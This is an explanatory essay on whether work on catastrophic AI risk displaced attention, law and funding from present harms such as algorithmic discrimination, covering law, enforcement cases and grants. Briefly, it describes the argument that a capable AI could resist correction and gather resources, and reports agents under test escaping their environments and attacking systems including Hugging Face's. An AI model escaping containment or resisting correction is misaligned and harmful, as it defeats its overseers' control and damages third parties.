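# Replies to the Charge That Catastrophic AI Risk Displaced Present Harms

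## What is the displacement charge, and how does the safety side reply?

The displacement charge is that work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) took attention, money, staff or lawmaking time away from harms that AI systems already cause. Critics pressed it hard in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and several well-known scientists publicly warned that AI might end human life. People who work on catastrophic risk mostly reject the charge. Their four main replies rest on different facts, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

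### The two camps

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, privacy loss, fraud and labour abuses. One example is face recognition software that lets an authority track individuals. Some writers also include environmental damage. In May 2023, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed to the water that data centres use for cooling, an estimated 360,000 gallons a day for a medium-sized centre.

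Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass death or comparable damage through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Existential risk is the part that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed version of the charge, uses "existential risk" in roughly that sense. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to extinction and describes two ways it could happen. People could cause it, by accident or on purpose, for instance by using a model to help make a pathogen, or the AI system itself could cause it. The argument for the second possibility is that nobody knows how to specify exactly what such a system should do, that almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running and gather resources, and that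 a system far more capable than people could resist their attempts to correct it.

The "safety side" means the people and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic risk. The label is loose, but it covers the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, and the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. "AI ethics critics" are researchers and advocates who focus on present harms and make the displacement charge. Many people in AI ethics do not make this charge. It also comes from outside the field; Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained about speculative predictions in similar terms.

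Many people worry about both existential risk and present harms. Jecker and colleagues want ethicists to take existential risk seriously alongside other problems. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, one of the first to object to the extinction warnings, told VentureBeat that there was room for concern about existential risk, though he had not yet seen evidence for it that he found highly credible.

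Riedl was reacting to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. On 30 May 2023 the center declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts signed the statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The next month the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors argued that doomsday talk encourages a race between nations, which suits tech companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also objected that such talk lets a small circle of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

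Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered the editorial in July. Huw Price was a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Matthew Connelly was its current director, so they were defending their own field. They called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They argued at greater length that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that no scientific discussion had come close to showing that an AI failure is improbable enough.

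Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a fuller version of the charge in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay published the same month. They did not deny that people can hold two worries, and they accepted that some research on extinction is worthwhile. They objected to making it a global priority, because a priority pulls resources from something else. They compared the risk to an asteroid strike, a real threat that societies spend little on because it is improbable. Both sides think that probability and severity should set priorities, and much of their disagreement about distraction is about how likely a catastrophe is.

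### The Politico report of October 2023

The charge became more concrete when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for some of Washington's AI advisers. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker whose main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and says its mission is unchanged (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The advisers were fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, trains people with technical expertise and helps them find placements of one or two years in Senate offices, committees, federal departments and think tanks.

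Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, relayed for Fortune that Politico had counted more than a dozen nonprofit-funded fellows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and the three senators leading it with him (Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young) each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the defence, homeland security and state departments and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay such salaries. Politico tied the fellows to a network that was pushing Washington towards long-term risks, "a focus critics fear will divert Congress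 from more immediate rules".

Two of those critics were computer scientists with long records on present harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico of a push to make long-term risk "the only thing we should care about", and summed up the case for it as "Terminator, blah blah blah". Deborah Raji, known for her audits of face recognition software, criticized the policy she thought the network wanted. In remarks repeated by The New American, a partisan magazine, she said that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime: "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further." Her complaint differs from the charge of distraction because, if she is right, a licensing law would do damage even if Congress had unlimited time for everything else.

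Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate body. Its founders had worked on the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own legal entity. The Daily Caller News Foundation quoted him as saying that the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows".

On paper, there was little separation in the first year. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $2,869,940 for a 2022 programme that carried its own name. The money went directly to fellows and to some of their hosts, and one fellow went to Heinrich's office. But the biographies Open Philanthropy published of that first class fit the picture of a lobbying corps rather poorly. Of the 15 fellows, ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. One AI fellow had worked on a Census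 Bureau project on bias, another had been a consumer protection paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission, and a third, who had researched algorithmic fairness, spent the fellowship on a project about equity in civic technology.

Politico established who funded the fellows and where they worked. It is much harder for outsiders to find out what the fellows advised, or whether any senator dropped an issue as a result. The fellowships were part of a larger build-up. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported the same month that several well-funded policy groups had just opened in the city. Most had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and ranks an AI catastrophe among its top concerns. The Center for AI Safety had recently registered its first federal lobbyist.

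The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* revived the story in late 2025, but hardly mentioned present harms. Its complaint was instead that fellows had worked on export controls for advanced chips, a cause that many effective altruists favour, while Horizon maintained that it takes no policy positions. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He may well be right, but a conflict of interest can exist without any harm to work on discrimination or privacy.

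### What the charge says was lost

Critics who speak of distraction have at least five losses in mind, and they often run them together.

The most familiar form of the charge is that catastrophic risk draws public attention away from present harms. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed VentureBeat to a comparison by Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known AI ethics critics, who likened the stream of extinction warnings to an attack that floods a server with traffic so that nobody else can get through. Jecker and colleagues argue more mildly that people give the subject more weight than its evidence deserves because it grabs headlines.

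Lawmaking time is scarcer than attention and easier to count. Richards and colleagues write that "governments only pass a certain number of laws each year" and add that a law built for a hypothetical superintelligence may fit present problems badly. For example, limits on the open release of models might make sense against a system that escapes human control but hinder transparency and competition.

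The charge about money is that grants for catastrophic AI risk would otherwise have gone to present harms. Riedl noted that worry is in infinite supply but research funding is not. According to Matsakis, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on risks from future AI by October 2023, but this spending took money from work on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have funded that work.

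The Politico story is about staff, the people who brief a senator or draft a bill. The displacement charge also covers researchers. Jernite thought the warnings about catastrophic risk put social pressure on colleagues who study other risks.

The last loss is the meaning of "AI risk". Riedl worried that repetition would make it seem normal to believe that only threats to civilisation matter. Whoever defines the term influences the other four losses, because a budget for "AI safety" can grow while covering fewer kinds of harm. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how witnesses and senators talked about AI's impacts in a Senate Judiciary subcommittee's hearings in 2023 and 2024, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. That supports the suspicion that a narrow group framed the problem for Congress. It is weaker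 evidence against the safety side, since companies have their own reasons for describing AI in a particular way.

Evidence on one of these losses does not settle whether the others occurred. Newspapers could cover biased algorithms more than ever while the only aide who briefs a committee chair on AI focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Foundations could spend more on fairness research in a year when no legislature takes up a fairness bill. The amount of attention can also rise while its share falls. If total coverage of AI triples and coverage of present harms doubles, defenders can accurately cite the increase and critics the smaller share.

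### The Distraction Argument

Most statements of the charge are a line or two in an interview. Swoboda and colleagues set out to give it a form that philosophers could test. They attribute the result to nobody in particular and call it the Distraction Argument. In outline it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - (a) it increases hype and investment;
   - (b) tech executives come to dominate the policy debate, where they argue for self-regulation;
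   - (c) AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - (d) politicians aim their bills at AI systems that may exist one day.
2. If the talk has these effects, it draws effort away from the harms of today's AI.

The conclusion is that it does draw effort away.

For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone if it did occur. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they attribute the rise to ChatGPT and suggest that the boom produced the fear of extinction, not the reverse. They note that academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the 2023 statement alongside executives, and that powerful industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played risks down. They grant that an industry campaign for self-regulation could distract lawmakers,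 but they attribute such a campaign to the profit motive.

The safety side finds little sign that companies or politicians are preoccupied with future risks. Google took Gemini's image generator offline in February 2024 over a present-day problem, its biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

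They reject the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum, and concern about one danger of a technology can spread to others. They concede that some distraction is possible in principle and in practice, because the two agendas can call for different work. Someone worried about present harms might work on removing bias and toxic material from training data, which would achieve nothing on certain accounts of existential risk. Overall, they judge the claims of distraction "largely unsupported".

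That verdict deserves some caution. One of the paper's seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a party to the dispute. The paper also relies on a single forum post from 2023 for evidence that attention to existential risk leaves other concerns intact or even strengthens them. The post's author worked in AI governance, leaned towards the safety side, and described each piece of evidence as weak on its own.

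The reconstruction also makes the critics' task harder than necessary, because its first premise requires all four effects when a critic needs to show only one. Two of the five losses are missing from it. The investment in effect (a) is commercial money, so the argument doesn't cover what foundations would otherwise have funded. It also leaves out staff, the subject of Politico's report.

### Four replies

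Brauner and Chan (2023), who had volunteered on the extinction statement, gave an early reply from the safety side in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a TIME article published that August. They argued that present harms and extinction risk have common root causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. Their example was an algorithm meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a stand-in for need, and because less had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. They cited Microsoft's rushed release of its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users, and the Dutch tax authority, which relied on AI risk profiles when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

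Brauner and Chan drew four proposals from this: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI developers, human control over critical decisions, and a shift of funding from making systems smarter to making them safer and studying their effects on society. They conceded that the two problems sometimes require different work.

Shared remedies are only one strand of the defence. In their general form, the four replies are these:

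1. Present harms already had laws, agencies and foundation money. Statutes against discrimination and fraud still apply when software does the damage, so newcomers who worked on catastrophe were not emptying a field that depended on them.
2. Catastrophic risk was neglected. Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives, and the safety side uses it as a sign of how much one more dollar or worker would achieve; some add that humanity may get only one chance to prevent the worst outcome.
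3. Evaluations and transparency rules serve both agendas. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and a transparency rule obliges developers to disclose such things as tests, incidents and safeguards. The reply is a claim of complementarity, which means that work on one cause also helps the other, and Brauner and Chan's case for audits is an early version of it.
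4. Biological and cyber misuse are concrete dangers that require no superintelligence. Price and Connelly were already listing weapons of mass destruction among the near-term threats in July 2023, and researchers have since tried to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out a task compared with other tools.

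## Did present harms already have laws and agencies when catastrophic risk had none?

The safety side's first reply starts from the fact that existing laws already covered some present harms from AI. A bank that turns away Black borrowers because of their race breaks American law whether a clerk or a computer program makes the decision. By 2023, the United States had several agencies that could act against discrimination, fraud and misuse of personal data, and the European Union had a data protection law with heavy fines. No comparable body was responsible for checking whether a new model could help someone make a weapon, or whether its developer could control the model.

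The best version of the reply is about what one more official or lawmaker could add, so it can hold even if regulators did not have present harms under control. Someone with evidence of biased hiring software could complain to an agency, sue the employer, or ask a legislature to tighten an existing statute, while someone with evidence that a model gave useful advice on pathogens could do little more than write to the company. A court can also compensate a rejected job applicant years later, but it can do nothing comparable after mass death, so any institution meant to prevent a catastrophe has to exist beforehand.

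### The scope of the 2023 summit

The British government reasoned in much this way when it planned the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction for participants and the public, focused the summit on the misuse of frontier models, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The government wrote that it did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias and discrimination, or mass automation, but considered these "best addressed by the existing international processes that are underway", together with each country's domestic work.

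The summit's organizers pointed to international work under way at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, and to the government's own white paper on AI regulation. They wanted the summit to complement these efforts, and they limited it to about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused.

This division of labour is sensible if somebody is also dealing with present harms, but in Britain that work was limited. In its March 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles to AI but gave them no new powers and no statutory duty to follow the principles. A British job applicant who suspected an algorithm of bias therefore still depended on the Equality Act 2010, data protection law and whatever time regulators could spare.

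Critics objected within hours of the announcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which warned that the focus on frontier AI risked overlooking many other harms and solutions. Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested other priorities, including electoral misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy. On 30 October non-profits and trade unions sent the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, an open letter that, according to the law firm Allen & Overy, criticised the guest list. The Ada Lovelace Institute also argued that "AI safety" could reasonably cover poor labour practices in the supply chain and the concentration of market power, in which case the organisers were using the term too narrowly.

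The programme supports the critics on the balance of topics. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight round tables from the first day, four of them about risks. Three dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances in capability and loss of control. The other, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Institute, dealt with crime, elections and inequality. Her group described the societal risks of known models as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The group on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for later models.

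Schaake's group also gave the organisers some support, since its members evidently agreed that governments already had relevant tools. They called for better use of those tools and for clarity about how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied.

### How existing law reaches AI

On 25 April 2023, six months before the summit, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues declared in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems as they do to other practices. The signatories led four American agencies: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said more bluntly in the CFPB's press release, "There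 is no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

The statement created no rights or obligations. Lawyers at WilmerHale (2023) thought it contained nothing new and took it as a tacit admission that a comprehensive AI law was unlikely in the near term. The lack of novelty helps the safety side's case because it means the agencies were describing powers they already had.

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking test that screens out one group much more than another without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in 1971. A rejected applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary to the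 business, but the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective, less harmful alternative. As a rule of thumb, federal guidelines from 1978 treat it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If a program advances 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7, which is below that threshold.

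Disparate impact matters a great deal for AI because a model can produce racially unequal results that nobody intended. A model trained on past hiring decisions rarely contains a rule about race, but it can pick up on addresses, schools or employment gaps that correlate with race.

Other statutes cover housing and credit. The Justice Department told a federal court that the Fair Housing Act applies to algorithms that screen tenants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, and in May 2022 the CFPB advised that this holds even when a lender's algorithm is too complex or too new to explain. To comply, a lender has to avoid models whose rejections it cannot explain.

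The FTC's main power is broader. The FTC Act bans deceptive practices, which are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It also bans unfair practices, which cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Neither test depends on the technology. In the joint statement, the FTC said it had warned companies against deploying AI without first taking steps to assess and reduce its risks, and had made some firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should never have collected.

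In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, restricts the use of personal data to make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. A company can make such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or a law specifically authorizes it. If the company relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human review and contest the decision. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

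The EU's Court of Justice extended this rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that a score counts as an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. The rule still applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add an employee at the end of the process, even if that employee changes little.

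### Two cases, from complaint to remedy

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In spring 2020 a woman applied with her real date of birth and received an immediate rejection. About a day later she applied again with identical information but a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview, as Legal Dive reported from the complaint.

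The EEOC (2023) alleged that iTutorGroup's application software automatically rejected more than 200 qualified people because they were women aged 55 or older or men aged 60 or older. It tried to reach an agreement out of court, then sued in May 2022 under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The two sides proposed a settlement in August 2023. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the company would pay $365,000 to applicants who could prove that it had rejected them in March or April 2020, half as back pay and half as compensation. Shared among 200 people, that is about $1,800 each. The company also had to train its managers and stop asking for birth dates, and the EEOC will monitor it for at least five years. iTutorGroup denied the allegations and had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States.

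Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) presented the case as the agency's first over AI bias in hiring. Lawyers at Seyfarth were more sceptical, noting that the complaint described only an age cut-off and a form that asked for birth dates. The settlement confirms that age discrimination law applies to software, which few people doubted. It is weak evidence that the EEOC could prove discrimination by a model that had learned its own criteria, because the alleged rule was explicit and one applicant happened to run a nearly perfect experiment on it.

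The case of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is the better test because its system did use AI. According to the FTC's complaint, the company ran facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The company and its contractors built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them poor-quality pictures from security cameras and employees' phones. The system produced thousands of false matches, including some with people whose alleged offences had taken place thousands of miles away. Employees acting on these alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police, sometimes in front of friends or family.

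The FTC did not have to prove that Rite Aid meant to discriminate. It alleged that the company had not checked its facial recognition system's accuracy before using it, had not tracked the rate of false matches, and had allowed low-quality images that made errors more likely. False matches were more common in stores in neighbourhoods the complaint described as "plurality" Black and Asian. The agency also charged Rite Aid with violating a 2010 data security order.

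The settlement proposed in December 2023 banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If it later used a similar system, it would have to tell people when it enrolled them or acted against them based on the system's output, test for errors, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. These are detailed rules for one technology, and the FTC based them on a general statute. But the settlement included no compensation for customers, and the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice.

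Both remedies came late. iTutorGroup's applicants waited more than three years for a settlement, and the FTC acted against Rite Aid three years after the company stopped using the system. Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy by then, and it closed its last stores in 2025, well before the ban would have expired.

### Why a law on the books is not enforcement

AI ethics critics can accept the joint statement and still reject the reply that present harms already had laws and agencies. Enforcing a law requires someone to discover the harm, prove it and have the staff to pursue it, and each of these is harder when an algorithm is involved.

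The worst problem is finding out that software was involved. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the software in its cameras and discouraged employees from revealing it. A shopper thrown out by a guard might have suspected prejudice, but she had no reason to suspect a false match. Job applicants face a similar problem because a rejection by software looks like any other. New York City tried to fill this gap with a law, enforced from July 2023, that requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to notify candidates and commission bias audits. Such a law would be redundant if older statutes already gave people enough information to complain.

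Violations can also be hard to prove. Chopra and colleagues conceded in the joint statement that many systems are "black boxes" whose workings are unclear, in some cases even to their developers, which makes it harder for anyone to know whether a system is fair. The CFPB was worried enough to invite engineers and data scientists to report their own employers. That was sensible, and it suggests the bureau did not expect to find everything through ordinary supervision.

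Staff are the third constraint. In the 2023 budget year the EEOC received about 81,000 new discrimination charges of every kind and filed 143 lawsuits. Its budget of some $455 million was large compared with anything governments spent on frontier models, but it had to cover nearly every employer in the country except the smallest. The FTC's roughly 1,200 employees also had a broad range of work, including merger review. Only a small share of either agency's work concerned AI, so it would be misleading to count all of their resources as devoted to AI's present harms.

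The safety side can fairly reply that weak enforcement calls for more money and stronger statutes, and that advocates for addressing present harms had agencies to strengthen and precedents to cite. That is still a better starting position than having no agency. But if enforcement needed strengthening, an extra lawyer or congressional aide working on present harms would have been useful in 2023, so the existence of the laws cannot show that diverting such people would have been harmless to that work.

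### What existed for catastrophic risk

Some existing laws also applied to catastrophic risks. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, although it has no inspectorate. A separate treaty bans chemical weapons and has an inspectorate. American law requires laboratories to register before they handle the most dangerous pathogens. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 make it a crime to break into computers.

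These laws apply to someone who uses AI to commit the crime, just as age discrimination law applies to an employer who uses software to reject applicants. A critic could therefore accuse the safety side of a double standard for counting general laws against discrimination but discounting those that cover pathogens. The best answer is that punishment deters employers, who want to stay in business, better than it deters terrorists. Weapons and hacking laws also targeted the attacker and put few duties on a company whose model had given the attacker useful advice.

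Before 2023, almost no agency inspected AI systems in advance for either present or catastrophic harms. No American or British agency had the task of testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, and no agency routinely tested hiring or lending algorithms for bias before companies used them. Present harms did have better remedies after the event. Regulators could even use those remedies against a frontier developer, as Italy's data protection authority did in spring 2023 when it had ChatGPT taken offline in the country for about four weeks over privacy.

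Governments then moved quickly on frontier models. Britain announced a taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million in initial funding, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit that November. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the institute would examine all the risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of control, but the government narrowed that remit when it renamed the institute in 2025. The institute had about 30 technical staff by the spring of 2024 and more than 100 a year or so later. The United States announced its own institute the week of the summit and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024, and its staff stayed much smaller than the British institute's.

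Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model. They relied on voluntary agreements, whereas the FTC and European data protection authorities can demand documents and issue binding orders.

The British figures are still awkward for the safety side. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law across Britain's economy and public sector, had a budget of about £17 million a year. Within months of its creation, the frontier AI taskforce had funding of £100 million, more than the commission received in five years. The taskforce's money was spread over more than one year, and Britain's data protection regulator was considerably larger than the equality commission. The money very probably would not have gone to equality law otherwise, but by the end of 2023 frontier risk in Britain did have an institution.

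### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

Legal protections against present harms then weakened, most of all at the federal level. In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed two EEOC commissioners, which left the commission without a quorum until October, and the agency removed its AI guidance from its website. In April he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest possible priority. The EEOC decided to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money.

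The order would probably have made little difference to the iTutorGroup case, since an explicit age limit is disparate treatment, or to the Rite Aid case, since the FTC relied on unfairness. But it takes away disparate impact, the legal theory that best fits machine learning. An official who may pursue only intentional discrimination has little basis for a case when a model has learned proxies for race from its training data.

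In April 2025 the CFPB's new leadership tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. Courts held up the dismissals, but in July Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. In November the bureau proposed to drop disparate impact from its credit rules. The FTC pulled back more selectively. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions to children, but in December it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, which it had accused of helping to generate fake reviews with its writing tool.

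New laws on present harms also faced delays. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination, covering decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026. The EU's AI Act was to impose duties on "high-risk" systems, such as hiring and credit software, from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay those duties until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The act's duties for general-purpose models, including extra ones for the most capable, had already taken effect in August 2025, ahead of those for high-risk systems.

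Some enforcement survived the federal retreat because an executive order does not repeal a statute. Private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact in hiring. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let age discrimination claims go forward as a nationwide collective action against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many employers. That July, the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle the state attorney general's allegations that the company's AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Europe's data protection law remained in force.

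The rollback is poor evidence for the displacement charge. The American officials behind it objected to disparate impact as a legal theory and to financial regulation in general, for reasons unrelated to human extinction. But it still weakens the reply, because anyone who said in 2023 that the CFPB and the EEOC were handling algorithmic bias was relying on institutions that a new administration could disable within a few months.

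### The FTC turns to frontier models

In 2026 the FTC began to use its consumer protection power on frontier safety. Cunningham (2026), in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, reported on 30 September that the agency had confirmed an investigation, opened that summer, into risks to consumers from the companies' technology. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that OpenAI's incident involved models under test compromising parts of Hugging Face's systems, although the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

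On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each was more than 50 pages long. The demands covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson told CBS News that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026) reported this in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* on the day the company began pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic told investors that the probe could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

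These documents suggest how an old statute could apply to an escaped model. If a company advertised its safeguards as reliable while its own records showed otherwise, the FTC could argue deception. If careless testing let a model break into other people's systems, the agency could argue unfairness, much as it did when Rite Aid deployed cameras without checking their accuracy. Others were already making such arguments in court. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, calling the company's conduct an unfair business practice, and a group of state attorneys general accused OpenAI of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

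Investigative demands gather evidence ahead of a possible lawsuit and do not establish that anyone broke the law. The agency's power depends on consumers being injured or misled, so it is poorly suited to a model that a company never sells and uses only in its own laboratory. It is also mostly a remedy after something has gone wrong, and the safety side argues that some accidents would leave no chance for a remedy. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has not adopted the safety side's view. He said that AI firms were trying to panic Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, much the same complaint that Deborah Raji made about licensing in 2023. He also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that AI companies must report and repair safety incidents immediately.

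The reply was broadly right in early 2023. Agencies could act on many present harms, however slowly, and no public body in Washington or London had the job of testing frontier models. The claim about catastrophic risk stopped being true in Britain between April and November 2023 and in the United States that November, with the creation of new institutes, although these had no power to compel anyone. The claim about present harms remained formally true until the first months of 2025. After that it still held for European data protection law, private lawsuits and some American states, but not for federal action on disparate impact. By October 2026 it was also hard to maintain that there was no legal power over frontier developers, since the FTC was using one that Congress had given it in 1938.

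## How much money did each side have?

People who defend work on catastrophic risk often claim that foundations were already paying for work on present harms and that almost no money went to catastrophic risk. Foundations were paying for work on present harms in 2023. Whether the second claim is true depends on the year, and partly on how one counts a Washington think tank that received $55 million in January 2019. By 2026 the second claim was false on any count. The largest funder on the safety side expected to commit over $1 billion that year, while the main coalition of foundations concerned with AI's effects on society had promised an average of $100 million a year.

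Funding announcements mix up pledges, commitments and payments. A pledge is a promise to give in future, often without named recipients. A commitment is an approved grant, which may be paid in instalments over several years. A payment is money the recipient has received. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund, which supports safety-side work, raised $20 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, and paid out $11.1 million. Few funders publish both numbers, and figures for payments are the hardest to find.

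### Money for work on present harms

The Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) are two of the best-known American groups that study present harms. Their founders, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, did the research on racial and gender bias in face recognition that helped persuade Amazon and IBM to pull back from the technology in 2020. AI for the People is a smaller nonprofit that works on race and technology. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of such groups, awarded them these grants between 2019 and 2023:

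| Recipient | Ford Foundation | MacArthur Foundation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.21m (2019); $0.20m (2020); $0.57m over five years (2021); $1.33m over three years (August 2023) | $0.50m over two years (2023) | $2.81m |
| AI for the People | $0.30m (2021) | $0.20m over two years (2021); $0.35m over two years (2023) | $0.85m |
| DAIR | $1.00m over three years (2021); $1.10m over two years (August 2023) | $1.00m over two years (2021) | $3.10m |

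The grants add up to $6.76 million, and nearly half of that came in 2023. Ford made its two largest awards in August, three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so these groups could still raise money when the argument was most intense. This is modest evidence, because a foundation can take months to approve a grant and MacArthur may have made its 2023 awards before the statement appeared.

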